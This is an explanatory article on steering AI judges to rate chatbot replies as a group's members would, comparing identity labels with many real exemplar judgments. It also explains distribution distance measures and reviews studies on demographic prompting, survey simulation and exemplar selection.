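# Steering AI judges with many real judgments from a group's members

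## Judges, groups and how agreement with a group is measured

An AI judge is a language model that rates a text, or chooses between two responses, in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to test chatbots and to produce training data for them, mainly because a model's ratings cost far less than people's. A developer can also ask a judge to rate as the members of one group would, either by giving it the group's name or by filling the prompt with judgments that real members have made. Comparing these two methods requires measuring how far a judge's ratings are from the group's, and counting right answers is a poor way to do that.

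Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong for her dying father to end his life with a doctor's help. Members of a religious denomination rate the chatbot's reply as poor, acceptable or good. The developer wants an AI judge that can rate the next ten thousand replies as the members would, without asking them again.

### From verdicts to training

A judge either grades one response for a property such as helpfulness or toxicity, or compares two responses and picks the better one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) treats both as the same kind of task, with an item, rating instructions and a fixed set of permitted answers.

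Comparisons matter most for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that an AI judge, rather than people, compares the responses.

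Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted an AI judge with instructions, optional worked examples, the pair of responses to compare and a closing cue for the answer, in that order. They used the probabilities the judge assigned to the answers "1" and "2" instead of a written verdict. To offset judges' tendency to favour a position, they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results. This gave soft labels, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which they used to train the reward model. In a shorter variant, the judge scored each response from 1 to 10, and the average of the scores, weighted by their probabilities and rescaled, was used directly as the reward in training.

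In Lee and colleagues' evaluation, human evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the human-feedback model's. They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. But they pooled their evaluators, so the results don't show how any particular group judged the summaries.

Such judgments are now used routinely. Anthropic has its Claude models rank possible responses against a written constitution and can train later versions on the rankings. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same methods are now also used for evaluation and to supply rewards in fields where answers can't be checked mechanically.

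The chatbot can therefore pick up any bias the judge has. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) compares *g*, the probability that people prefer one response to another, with g̃, the probability that the judge does. The feedback is biased wherever the two differ. This definition does not specify which people are meant. If the denomination and the general public have different values of *g* for the reply on assisted dying, no single g̃ can be unbiased for both.

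### Two targets

Evaluators usually check a judge by comparing its ratings with a "gold label", a single correct answer for each item, which they get by pooling several human ratings. Guerdan and colleagues point out that many items have no single correct answer, because the criteria are ambiguous or because raters disagree on principle.

Assisted dying is plainly an item of that kind, even inside one church. Leppert (2026), in *About 6 in 10 Americans don’t have moral objections to medical aid in dying*, reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,937 US adults. Among Catholics, 40% called the practice morally wrong, 31% morally acceptable and 27% not a moral issue, although Catholic doctrine prohibits it. The most common single answer is "morally wrong". Yet 59% of Catholics chose one of the two answers that raise no moral objection, so merging those two options would turn the majority label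 around. (Opinions of the practice are also a different thing from ratings of a chatbot's reply. A Catholic who thinks assisted dying wrong may still rate a careful, balanced reply as good.)

A developer may want a judge to give the group's typical answer, a single verdict that most members would recognise as theirs. Or the developer may want the judge to match the spread of members' answers, so that if 60% of members would rate the reply poor, the judge puts a 60% probability on "poor". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) defines this second aim as a model being as likely to give each response as the reference population is. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish this aim from steerability, which means that a model follows a stated perspective faithfully, and warn that success at one is not evidence of success at the other.

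Giving a group's typical answer and matching its spread of answers can conflict. If 60% of members rate a reply poor, 30% acceptable and 10% good, a judge that always answers "poor" agrees with a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A judge that draws its answers in those proportions agrees only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). The typical answer therefore suits a developer who needs one verdict per reply, but not one who wants to know how divided the members are. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* also cautions that a model matching the spread will sometimes produce a harmful answer because some people hold it, and that its randomness is unwelcome where behaviour needs tight control.

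Only part of the spread in ratings is disagreement. Guerdan and colleagues split the variation in human ratings into real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of forcing a rater to choose between two answers they find reasonable. A member torn between "poor" and "acceptable" has to tick one, so the data record a firmer opinion than the member holds.

Using several models does not supply the missing variety. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. The models' errors overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine models missed the human majority answer on 51 items.

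### Telling a judge whom to represent

The simplest instruction is an identity label, a short statement of group membership such as "rate this reply as a Catholic would". All other information about the group must then come from associations the model formed in training, which may be outdated or exaggerated.

A written description of values gives the judge more information. Anthropic's constitution is a long example, though it sets out the company's intentions for Claude, not the views of a population. For a denomination, the developer might write a page on what members believe about suffering, the duties of doctors and the sanctity of life. Somebody has to decide what goes on that page, and they can get it wrong. Judging by the Pew figures, an accurate summary of official Catholic teaching would misdescribe the views of more than half of Catholics.

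The remaining option is to put real judgments in the judge's prompt as exemplars. An exemplar is a case together with the judgment a person or group gave on it. A member exemplar gives one person's answer ("this member rated the reply poor"), while a group-share exemplar gives percentages for the whole group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used group-share exemplars. For each survey question, the prompt included the five most similar questions with the group's true answers to them. Researchers call each exemplar a shot, so this was a five-shot prompt, while a "many-shot" prompt has dozens to thousands of exemplars.

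Exemplars work through in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, the numerical settings that training produces. The same judge can therefore stand in for Catholics in one call and Baptists in the next. Wu and Bodhwani consider observed judgments stronger evidence of people's preferences than descriptors. They note that exemplars will show when two groups judge alike, whereas a label can lead the model to produce a difference. One weakness they identify is that a rating depends on the question and the responses offered, and nobody can endorse a view that was not among the options.

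The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how many exemplars a prompt can hold. It is measured in tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. This limit was once severe, but Gemini models now come with 1 million tokens as standard, according to Google Cloud's *Long context*, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, released in September 2026, has the same. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so 1 million tokens is about 2,500 pages. If each exemplar, consisting of a question, a chatbot's reply and a rating, takes 500 tokens, about 2,000 fit. At Fable 5.1's list price of $10 per million input tokens, each verdict from a full prompt costs about $10.

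### Two distances

Comparing a judge with a group requires the judge's own spread of answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took the probabilities that a model assigned to the answer letters and rescaled them to sum to 1. Meister and colleagues also asked models to write out 30 sample answers in a row or to state the percentages. When they told models the bias of a coin and asked for a flip, the probabilities on "heads" and "tails" were badly wrong, while the stated percentages were much closer.

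Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of answer shares, *P* and *Q*:

$$TV(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}|P(k)-Q(k)|$$

The measure runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap). If the members split 60/30/10 over poor, acceptable and good, and the judge gives 80/15/5, the differences are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. They sum to 0.40, and half of that is 0.20, so a fifth of the judge's answers would have to change to match the members' split. Meister and colleagues average this measure over questions and groups and call it distributional alignment, though a lower number is better.

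In the Pew survey, White evangelical Protestants split 60/18/20 over the answers that Catholics split 40/31/27. The total variation distance between the two groups is also 0.20, so an error of that size is as large as the error from using one group's split in place of the other's.

Total variation ignores the order of the answers. Santurkar and colleagues give the case of a question that everyone answers with "A great deal". A model that always answers "A fair amount" and a model that always answers "Not at all" both get the worst possible score, though one of them is a good deal nearer. They therefore use the Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, which counts the share of answers that must move and weights it by how far along the scale they move. With *N* answers one step apart it is

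$$W(P,Q)=\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}|F_P(k)-F_Q(k)|$$

where *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at step *k* or below. The members' running totals are 0.60 and 0.90, the judge's are 0.80 and 0.95, and the gaps of 0.20 and 0.05 add up to 0.25 scale steps. Moving the answers by hand gives the same figure: shift 0.15 of them one step, from poor to acceptable, and 0.05 two steps, from poor to good. Santurkar and colleagues divide by the largest possible distance, *N* − 1, and subtract from 1, which turns 0.25 into an alignment score of 0.875, where higher is better.

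The Wasserstein distance requires answers that have a natural order, such as poor, acceptable and good. Pew's "not a moral issue" has no obvious place on a scale from "wrong" to "acceptable", so total variation is the safer choice for answers like that.

### What a majority label hides

Here are five imaginary judges of the same reply, with the members still at 60/30/10.

| Judge's shares (poor/acceptable/good) | Total variation | Wasserstein distance | Top answer matches the majority? |
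|---|---|---|---|
| 80/15/5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | yes |
| 40/30/30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | yes |
| 100/0/0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | yes |
| 45/50/5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| 33/33/33 | 0.27 | 0.50 | tie |

When judges are scored by accuracy against the majority label, the judge that leaves out 40% of the members gets a perfect score, and the 45/50/5 judge gets zero even though its shares are closest to the group's by Wasserstein distance. To compute accuracy, Lee and colleagues turn a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4 into 1 to 0, so a nearly undecided judge looks the same as a certain one. For summaries, they also kept only the examples where human annotators were highly confident, which removes much of the disagreement before testing.

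Real data show the same thing. In one set of ratings of summaries for consistency, 89% of the majority scores were a 5, so an annotator who always answered 5 would reach an accuracy of 0.89 (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Meister and colleagues scored an imaginary model that puts all its probability on each group's actual most popular answer. Its average total variation was 0.71, about twice as bad as the 0.36 from spreading probability evenly across the answers, which takes no knowledge of the group. The choice of measure also changes which judge a developer selects. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity, the usual validation methods selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one selected after allowing for ambiguity in the ratings.

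The majority label can be unreliable. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) cites an earlier project that collected 100 labels per item for selected parts of two standard language datasets. The new majority differed from the original label on 25% of the selected items in one dataset and 32% in the other.

These distances can also miss errors. Wu and Bodhwani construct a population of two equal halves, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%, and a model that swaps the two rates. The total variation distance is 0 for the whole population but 0.6 for each half. An error like this could go unnoticed in a denomination whose older and younger members disagree. A small distance can also hide the loss of a minority view. If the group splits 70/20/10 and the judge gives 70/30/0, the distance is only 0.10, even though the judge gives no weight to the answer that one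 member in ten chose.

Small differences between judges are somewhat unreliable because the group's shares are estimates. When Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the true distributions and compared them with those distributions, sampling error alone produced an average total variation of 0.115.

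## What happens when a judge is given only a group's name

An identity label adds only a few words to a prompt and requires no survey. Real judgments cost money to collect, so they are worth collecting only if they bring a judge closer to the group than a label does. In tests on text ratings, labels often leave a judge no closer to the group and sometimes push it further away. Labels do better on survey questions, mainly where groups differ a lot and the difference is well known.

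### Twenty-three judges, with and without a label

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) reports the most detailed of these tests. In it, 23 models that anyone can download, with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, rated how intimate a tweet was, how offensive a Reddit comment was, or how polite a workplace email was, each on a five-point scale. The 7,210 texts already had 43,402 ratings from 971 people who had reported their gender, age, race and education.

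Each model rated the texts without a label and then with a line such as "In terms of race or ethnicity, you are White". Some labels named one attribute and others two, such as Black and woman. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the five answers with the ratings from people who fitted the label. Their score *s* is the alignment score described earlier, and with five possible answers a difference of 0.25 in it equals one scale step. The label's effect is the change in that score:

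$$\Delta s = s(\text{judge with label},\ \text{group}) - s(\text{judge without label},\ \text{group})$$

Both terms use the same texts and the same people's ratings, so only the label differs. A positive Δ*s* means the label brought the judge closer to the group.

One Reddit comment in the data curses politicians who restrict what women can do with their bodies. All four men who rated it chose the second or third point of the offensiveness scale. Of the four women, two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle and one chose "very offensive". Without a label, Llama 70B put 52% of its probability on the fourth point. The label "man" shifted it down the scale and raised its score against the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. With the label "woman", it put 84% on "not offensive at all". Its score against the women's ratings rose only from 0.64 to 0.67, because half of the women had chosen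 something else.

Four raters are very few, and many Black and Asian groups had only one rater per text. The results are therefore meaningful only as averages over many texts.

### Whom the labels helped

Without a label, the judges matched White raters better than Black or Asian raters, and college graduates better than people with less education. They matched men and women about equally well. The gap in score between White and Black raters averaged 0.089, or about 0.36 of a scale step, for base models, which are trained only to predict text. It averaged 0.047, or about 0.19 of a step, for instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow instructions and give answers people prefer.

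Part of the gap arises because a group with more raters per text has a wider spread of ratings, which a model's ratings can overlap more easily. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept one random rating per group for each text, most of the base models' gap disappeared, but every instruction-tuned model was still closest to White raters. The pattern for education is less certain, though nine of the twelve instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high-school education or less when rating offensiveness.

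Labels improved ten of the eleven base models, and the average gain across all eleven was 0.014. Of the twelve instruction-tuned models, five improved, two stayed the same and five got worse, for an average change of roughly zero. Labels brought the instruction-tuned judges closer to White raters, men, and people with a college degree or a high-school education, but further from Black and Asian raters, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters.

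Most of the harm came from the offensiveness task, where the label "Black" worsened results by 0.074 and the combination of "Black" and "woman" worsened them by 0.087, about a third of a scale step. On politeness, labels did not worsen results for any minority group. The table compares how far each group's offensiveness ratings differ from the overall average with how far its label shifted the instruction-tuned judges' ratings, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

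| Group | Real difference from average | Shift caused by the label |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the label "woman" made judges rate the comments as clearly more offensive. The label "Black" shifted judges' ratings in the right direction, but by 1.5 times the real difference.

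Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation. If a judge started at the human average, a shift of 0.080 would still leave it closer to Black raters than no shift would. But the instruction-tuned judges' offensiveness ratings were not too low to begin with, so a label that raised them moved the judge further from people's answers. Across judges and labels, the more a label raised the offensiveness rating, the more the judge's alignment fell (a correlation of −0.93). On politeness, the judges started far too low, at 0.38 against a human average of 0.58, so labels that raised their ratings improved the match. Yet only 5 of 11 labels moved the judges in the direction that the group actually differed, so even the gains on politeness are weak evidence that the models can predict how these groups judge.

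Each of the eleven base models has the same family and size as its instruction-tuned version, and labels helped the base models with every group. This suggests that instruction tuning is a source of the unequal effect. But without any label, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.077 higher than the base models, several times what a base model gained from a label, so switching to a base model would not solve the problem. Model size had almost no correlation with the label's effect, so a bigger model would not help either, at least up to 70 billion parameters. With a different wording, in which the model states its own identity in an interview, labels harmed the instruction-tuned judges' match with all sixteen groups.

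### Why a profile says so little about a rater

An earlier test gave similarly mixed results. Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, asked nine models questions such as how offensive a White person would find a text, and compared each answer with the group's average rating. When the prompt named no group, all nine models' answers were closer to White raters' judgments than to those of Black or Asian raters. Naming the group helped GPT-3.5 predict how offensive Black raters would find a comment, but made no difference for GPT-4. It increased both models' errors in predicting Black raters' judgments of politeness. Some models also refused to answer more often when the prompt named certain groups, including Black people.

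These two studies take their offensiveness and politeness ratings from the same American dataset, POPQUORN, so they are not independent. Only about 250 people rated offensiveness in that dataset. The studies' agreement shows that the result holds for many models, but not that it would hold for other raters.

The models may just lack training on how different groups rate. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B (training it further, which changes its weights) on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered the same three tasks plus the sentiment of tweets and the safety of chatbot conversations. One version received only the text, another also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, and a third received the text and an ID number for the rater.

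For new texts rated by people in the training data, the demographic profile improved predictions somewhat, and the ID number improved them much more. Adding the profile to the ID gave no further gain. For raters not in the training data, the profile barely improved predictions over the text alone. If the model had learned how older women rate, for example, the profile should also have improved predictions for older women who weren't in the training data.

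The model had apparently used rare profiles to identify individual raters. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so her profile identifies her just as an ID number would. When Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters with unique profiles from those with common ones, they found that the gains came mainly from the unique profiles, with no consistent gain for the common ones.

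A person's past ratings therefore hold information that their demographics do not. The ID versions also came closest to the real spread of ratings on texts that divided people, which matters to a developer who wants to know how divided a denomination is. But this experiment tested predictions about individuals, and a label that reveals almost nothing about one Catholic could still help a judge estimate the share of Catholics who would rate a reply as poor. How much it can help depends on how much the groups differ, and in these data they differ little. Even Black raters' offensiveness ratings exceed the average by only 0.052, a fifth of a scale step.

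### Newer models and larger differences

Countries differ more than that on religion or the role of women, so a model can infer more from a country's name. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four large models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey, covering 13 countries in seven languages. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, are newer than any of those above. One prompt asked the model to answer as if it were from the country, and another asked it to predict how someone from there would answer. The table shows the distance between the models' answers and the country's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

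| Model | No country named | "As if you are from…" | Predicting someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Naming the country helped all four models, and three of them did clearly better when predicting than when role-playing. Most of the distance remained, though some of it was unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question. If a country divides evenly between two options, either answer is at a distance of 0.5.

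The gains were largest on religion, and for countries such as Jordan, Egypt and India. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained only 0.010 to 0.025, and Qwen got worse. Questions about trust in institutions stayed hard for most of the models. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models track large, familiar contrasts better than fine ones. This suggests that the denomination's name would help a judge predict whether members believe in God, but it's much less clear that it would help predict how they rate a careful reply about assisted dying.

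Because the study did not compare older and newer versions of any one model, it can't show whether labels work better than they used to. Tests on still newer models are not encouraging. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6-sol answer eight two-sided policy questions as 640 imaginary Koreans, and compared the results with national surveys. Without any persona, the model's share for each side was off by 41 percentage points on average. Telling the model that it was a Korean citizen reduced the error to 39 points, and giving it a sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30. Adding a full life story did not reduce the error further.

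The labels removed about a quarter of the error. But guessing 50% on every question would have been wrong by only 9 points, because Koreans were fairly evenly divided on most questions. The simulated citizens were less evenly divided, and all 640 preferred flexible working to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of real respondents.

The model did no better on differences between groups. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the right direction 49 times and in the wrong direction 51 times, with 10 ties. Most of the variety within groups was also missing. When Jang and colleagues used the original questionnaire, two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region picked an identical pair of options 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people. The five other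 models Jang and colleagues tested had similar average errors on the two-sided questions, and none got the direction of group differences right in more than half of the comparisons.

Labels did somewhat better when the same researchers tested them on a 2017 South Korean poll about nuclear reactors, using profiles that included occupation and political party. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the models usually identified the more supportive group. But their estimates of each group's support were off by 10 to 32 points on average.

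Party labels do the opposite and make groups seem too different. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), GPT-6.1-Sol received each respondent's demographics, party and ideology. The gap between its simulated parties was 2.2 times the real gap, while the variation within each party was 41% of the real variation. Its results were the most extreme of the models tested, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

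### The case for labels

People are not very good at guessing what a group thinks either. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked people and models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find an online comment toxic. They compared the guesses with answers from at least 50 members of that group per comment. For all three groups, a single estimate from a GPT model had a lower average error than a single person's guess.

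It could also beat asking one real member. One member's answer is an unbiased sample of the group but a noisy one. If *V* is the variance of members' answers, the average of *k* members has an expected squared error of *V*/*k*. A model's estimate has some systematic bias *b* but little random variance *v*, so it is the better estimate whenever

$$b^2 + v < \frac{V}{k}$$

For women's ratings, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five members, which is useful but still rough. When a comment divides a group evenly, *V* is 0.25, and the average of four members is typically off by 25 percentage points.

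Differences between the tests may partly explain why this result looks at odds with the failures above. Amin and colleagues asked the model for a percentage, while Occhipinti and colleagues had it answer as a member of the group and measured the probabilities it assigned to each answer. The country test also found that models do better when predicting than when answering as a member, and the percentages models state directly are more accurate than those calculated from their answers. The wording can't explain everything, since Sun and colleagues also asked what a group would think and still found no reliable benefit.

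The standard of comparison matters more, because a judge can beat a single human guess by recognising toxic comments in general, without knowing anything about the group. When Amin and colleagues tested how well models captured the difference between men's and non-binary people's ratings of each comment, human guessers did better than most models. In a separate dataset of chatbot conversations, errors grew as the group became more specific and tended to be larger for less common racial groups. The researchers also warn against extending their result to politics or cultural values without further checks.

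Labels can be valuable when combined with other data. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes personas built from people's recorded behaviour. Matching these personas to demographic groups by people's true attributes consistently brought simulated answers closer to real survey answers, as measured by total variation distance. A developer who holds members' judgments may therefore still want to know who made them.

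It's also possible to get more out of a label than one prompt does. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, start with a survey question and the name of a country, and turn the name into many simulated people. The method has four steps:

1. A model chooses which attributes matter for the question. Age and gender are always included, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
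2. The method lists every combination of these attributes and multiplies their shares of the population to estimate each group's size. If 10% of a country are women in their thirties and 30% of the population have degrees, women in their thirties with degrees count as 3%. This treats attributes as independent, which they often aren't, so a model then removes implausible combinations.
3. For each remaining group, a model writes a typical persona and several different perspectives that people like this might hold.
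4. A model predicts a spread of answers for each perspective. The method averages these within each group and then across groups.

The researchers tested four small models on 2,088 questions and 131 countries. They measured error by Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for a perfect match. The method reduced this distance by 11% to 36%, depending on the model, compared with only naming the country. It needs no survey answers, but it needs many more model calls than a single prompt.

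Variety within groups mattered. With one of the models, Wu and colleagues compared the full method with a version that had only one perspective per group. In countries with detailed survey records, using several perspectives cut the distance for individual groups from 0.38 to 0.27, so the improvement didn't come only from errors cancelling out at the national level.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by their estimated size, which suggests that the simulated groups are still not very accurate. If each group's answers were right, weighting by size should work better, unless the size estimates were poor. Some of the gain may come from spreading the answers out, which corrects the models' tendency to put nearly all of them on one option. Demographics seem to help somewhat, because removing them while keeping several viewpoints usually made the results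 worse.

The same study also compares the simulated people with a method that fine-tunes the models on countries' actual answers to other questions. With Mistral-7B, fine-tuning reached a distance of 0.217, the lowest for any model and method on that test, against 0.292 for the simulated people. With the other three models it did worse than the simulated people, and with Qwen2.5-7B its distance was 0.539, higher than when the model was given only the country's name.

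## Choosing members, cases and a prompt format

A developer who uses real judgments instead of a label has to decide which group members to ask, which of their judgments to show the AI judge, and how to format them in the prompt. The choice of members also changes which answer counts as correct.

### Who counts as a member

A denomination's members could be everyone who claims to belong to it, everyone who regularly attends its services, or everyone on its official rolls. Rolls often include people who stopped coming years ago and leave out people who attend regularly but never joined.

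Suppose 30% of self-described members attend weekly, and 50% of those weekly attenders rate the chatbot's reply on assisted dying as poor, compared with 20% of the other members. Then 29% of all self-described members rate it poor (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2), which is 21 points below the figure for weekly attenders. A judge can't match both figures, and adding exemplars won't show which one the developer should aim for.

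Researchers often define groups in ways that are convenient. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Spica*, sorted Americans by party and by whether they said they regularly took part in religious activities, partly because the researchers could reliably recruit such people online. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, counted survey respondents as "old people" if they were born in or before 1980. The researchers took this rule from a Reddit forum because one of the models they tested was trained on its posts.

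It also matters what members are asked. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), people distinguish what they would choose themselves from what their culture expects. In scenarios set in their own country, they often recognised the expectation but were more willing to go against it. Asking Catholics how they rate a reply could therefore give quite different results from asking how a Catholic ought to rate it.

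The members who answer may also be unusual. If 60 of 100 volunteers attend weekly, 38% of the sample will rate the reply poor, though the true figure is 29%. Survey weights correct this by counting each weekly attender as 0.5 of a person (30% ÷ 60%) and each of the others as 1.75 (70% ÷ 40%). The correction has a price, because a few people now count for a lot. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

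$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i w_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where *w* is each person's weight. Here it gives 73, so the 100 volunteers provide about as much information as 73 members drawn at random. A developer can apply weights directly when calculating group shares. With member exemplars, the equivalent is to draw members for the prompt with probabilities proportional to their weights.

### How many members to ask

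Even a perfectly random sample gives only an estimate of the group's shares. If the true share is *p* and *n* members answer, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About two samples in three fall within one standard error of the true share, and about 19 in 20 fall within two. The table gives the standard error for a true share of 30%, and the average total variation distance between a sample and the true shares when members split 60/30/10 over three answers.

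| Members asked | Standard error of a 30% share | Average total variation, 60/30/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 0.10 |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 0.05 |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 0.025 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many members. With 25 members, the sample share could plausibly fall anywhere from 12% to 48%. An exemplar that reads "44% of members rated this reply poor" looks precise, and the judge has no information about the sample size unless the prompt states that the figure came from 25 people.

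Dividing the group makes estimates less precise. If the developer splits 400 members by age and attendance into four equal cells, each cell has 100 people and its estimate has twice the error of the whole group's. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting the size of each cell and checking that the data support the finer division. They also mention partial pooling, which moves a small cell's estimate towards that of a larger group. This makes the estimate less variable but assumes that the cell resembles the larger group.

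A fixed budget also forces a choice between more members and more cases per member. Two thousand judgments could come from 100 members rating 20 cases each, or from 2,000 members rating one each. Estimating group shares requires many ratings of the same case, while member exemplars can use a case that only one person has rated.

### Which cases to show

The usual choice is to show the judge the cases most similar to the new one. For a new reply on assisted dying, members' ratings of other replies about dying should help the judge more than their ratings of replies about fasting. Software can measure similarity by shared words, as *Bridging the Gap* (2025) did in choosing examples for models that predict human disagreement, or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning.

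A random set of cases shows the judge more accurately how strict and how divided members usually are. It will also include many cases on which members judge like everyone else. Wu and Bodhwani consider these as informative as the cases on which members differ from others, because a model that predicts a difference where none exists is amplifying a stereotype.

The developer could instead pick the cases on which groups differ most, because these show most clearly what is distinctive about the denomination. With small samples, many of those differences will be due to chance. Suppose 25 members and 25 outsiders rate each of 200 replies, and for each reply, 30% of both populations would call it poor. The standard error of the gap between the two samples is 13 points, so about 10 of the 200 replies will show a gap of 25 points or more. A developer who picked the ten largest gaps would fill the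 prompt with differences that don't exist in the populations. To guard against this, the developer can pick the cases using half of the raters and take the shares for the prompt from the other half.

Published results also tend to come from divisive cases. Meister and colleagues drew their American survey questions from a set chosen because groups often disagreed on them, so their results provide little evidence about whether a judge would invent differences between groups on ordinary questions.

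### Retrieval that uses the group's own ratings

Chen and colleagues' SPICA method was an early attempt to choose cases by more than similarity. Each case in its bank has a user's message, replies written to follow five different strategies, and individuals' 1-to-5 ratings of how appropriate each reply is. The researchers generated new replies because existing chatbots tend to answer alike, which can leave a group with no reply it likes.

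The method computes two scores for each case from one group's ratings. If $r_{p,y}$ is person *p*'s rating of reply *y*, they are

$$\text{stability}=-\operatorname{mean}_{y}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{p}(r_{p,y})\big],\qquad \text{contrast}=\operatorname{mean}_{p}\big[\operatorname{Var}_{y}(r_{p,y})\big]$$

Stability is high when members agree about each reply. Contrast is high when each member strongly prefers some replies to others. Here are three imaginary cases with two members and two replies.

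| Case | Member 1's ratings | Member 2's ratings | Stability | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members agree and care | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Members are indifferent | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Members disagree | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | −4 | 4 |

SPICA adds these scores to ordinary similarity, using weights from a linear regression fitted separately for each group. The regression predicts how much the group's ratings of a stored case will differ from its ratings of the new one. For the two non-religious groups, the weight on similarity sometimes had the wrong sign, meaning that the most similar cases were often worse guides to the group's ratings.

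Both scores describe a single group, so SPICA favors cases on which that group's members share firm views, whether or not other groups share them. This suits its purpose of having a chatbot write replies that the group will like. Favoring such cases could harm a judge that should match the spread of members' ratings, because it would make the members look more united than they are.

In the test, 544 people in four groups (religious and non-religious Democrats and Republicans) rated replies to messages from PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The design guaranteed only two ratings per case from each group. If 30% of a group would give a particular rating, an estimate of that share from two ratings has a standard error of 32 percentage points. A stability score based on two people is hardly more reliable.

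New participants then rated replies to 75 unseen messages. The table shows how much higher they rated GPT-4o's replies with exemplars than without, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Similar cases, best reply only | SPICA, best and worst replies |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

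Retrieving exemplars by similarity made replies worse for Republicans, even though the exemplars showed Republicans' own preferences. SPICA made replies very slightly better for everyone, but across all groups together no method was significantly better than another. Non-religious Republicans' gain from SPICA over similarity retrieval was barely significant (p = 0.044), and non-religious Democrats preferred the replies from similarity retrieval. With Llama 3 8B, exemplars made almost no difference.

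The comparison also varied more than the choice of cases, so that choice may not explain the improvement. SPICA's prompts showed the group's most and least preferred replies to each message, while the baseline's showed only the most preferred. In a separate test of four prompt layouts with GPT-4o, all using SPICA's retrieval, showing a liked and a disliked reply worked best. A judge probably needs both kinds even more, since it can hardly learn what members reject from a prompt that contains only replies they like.

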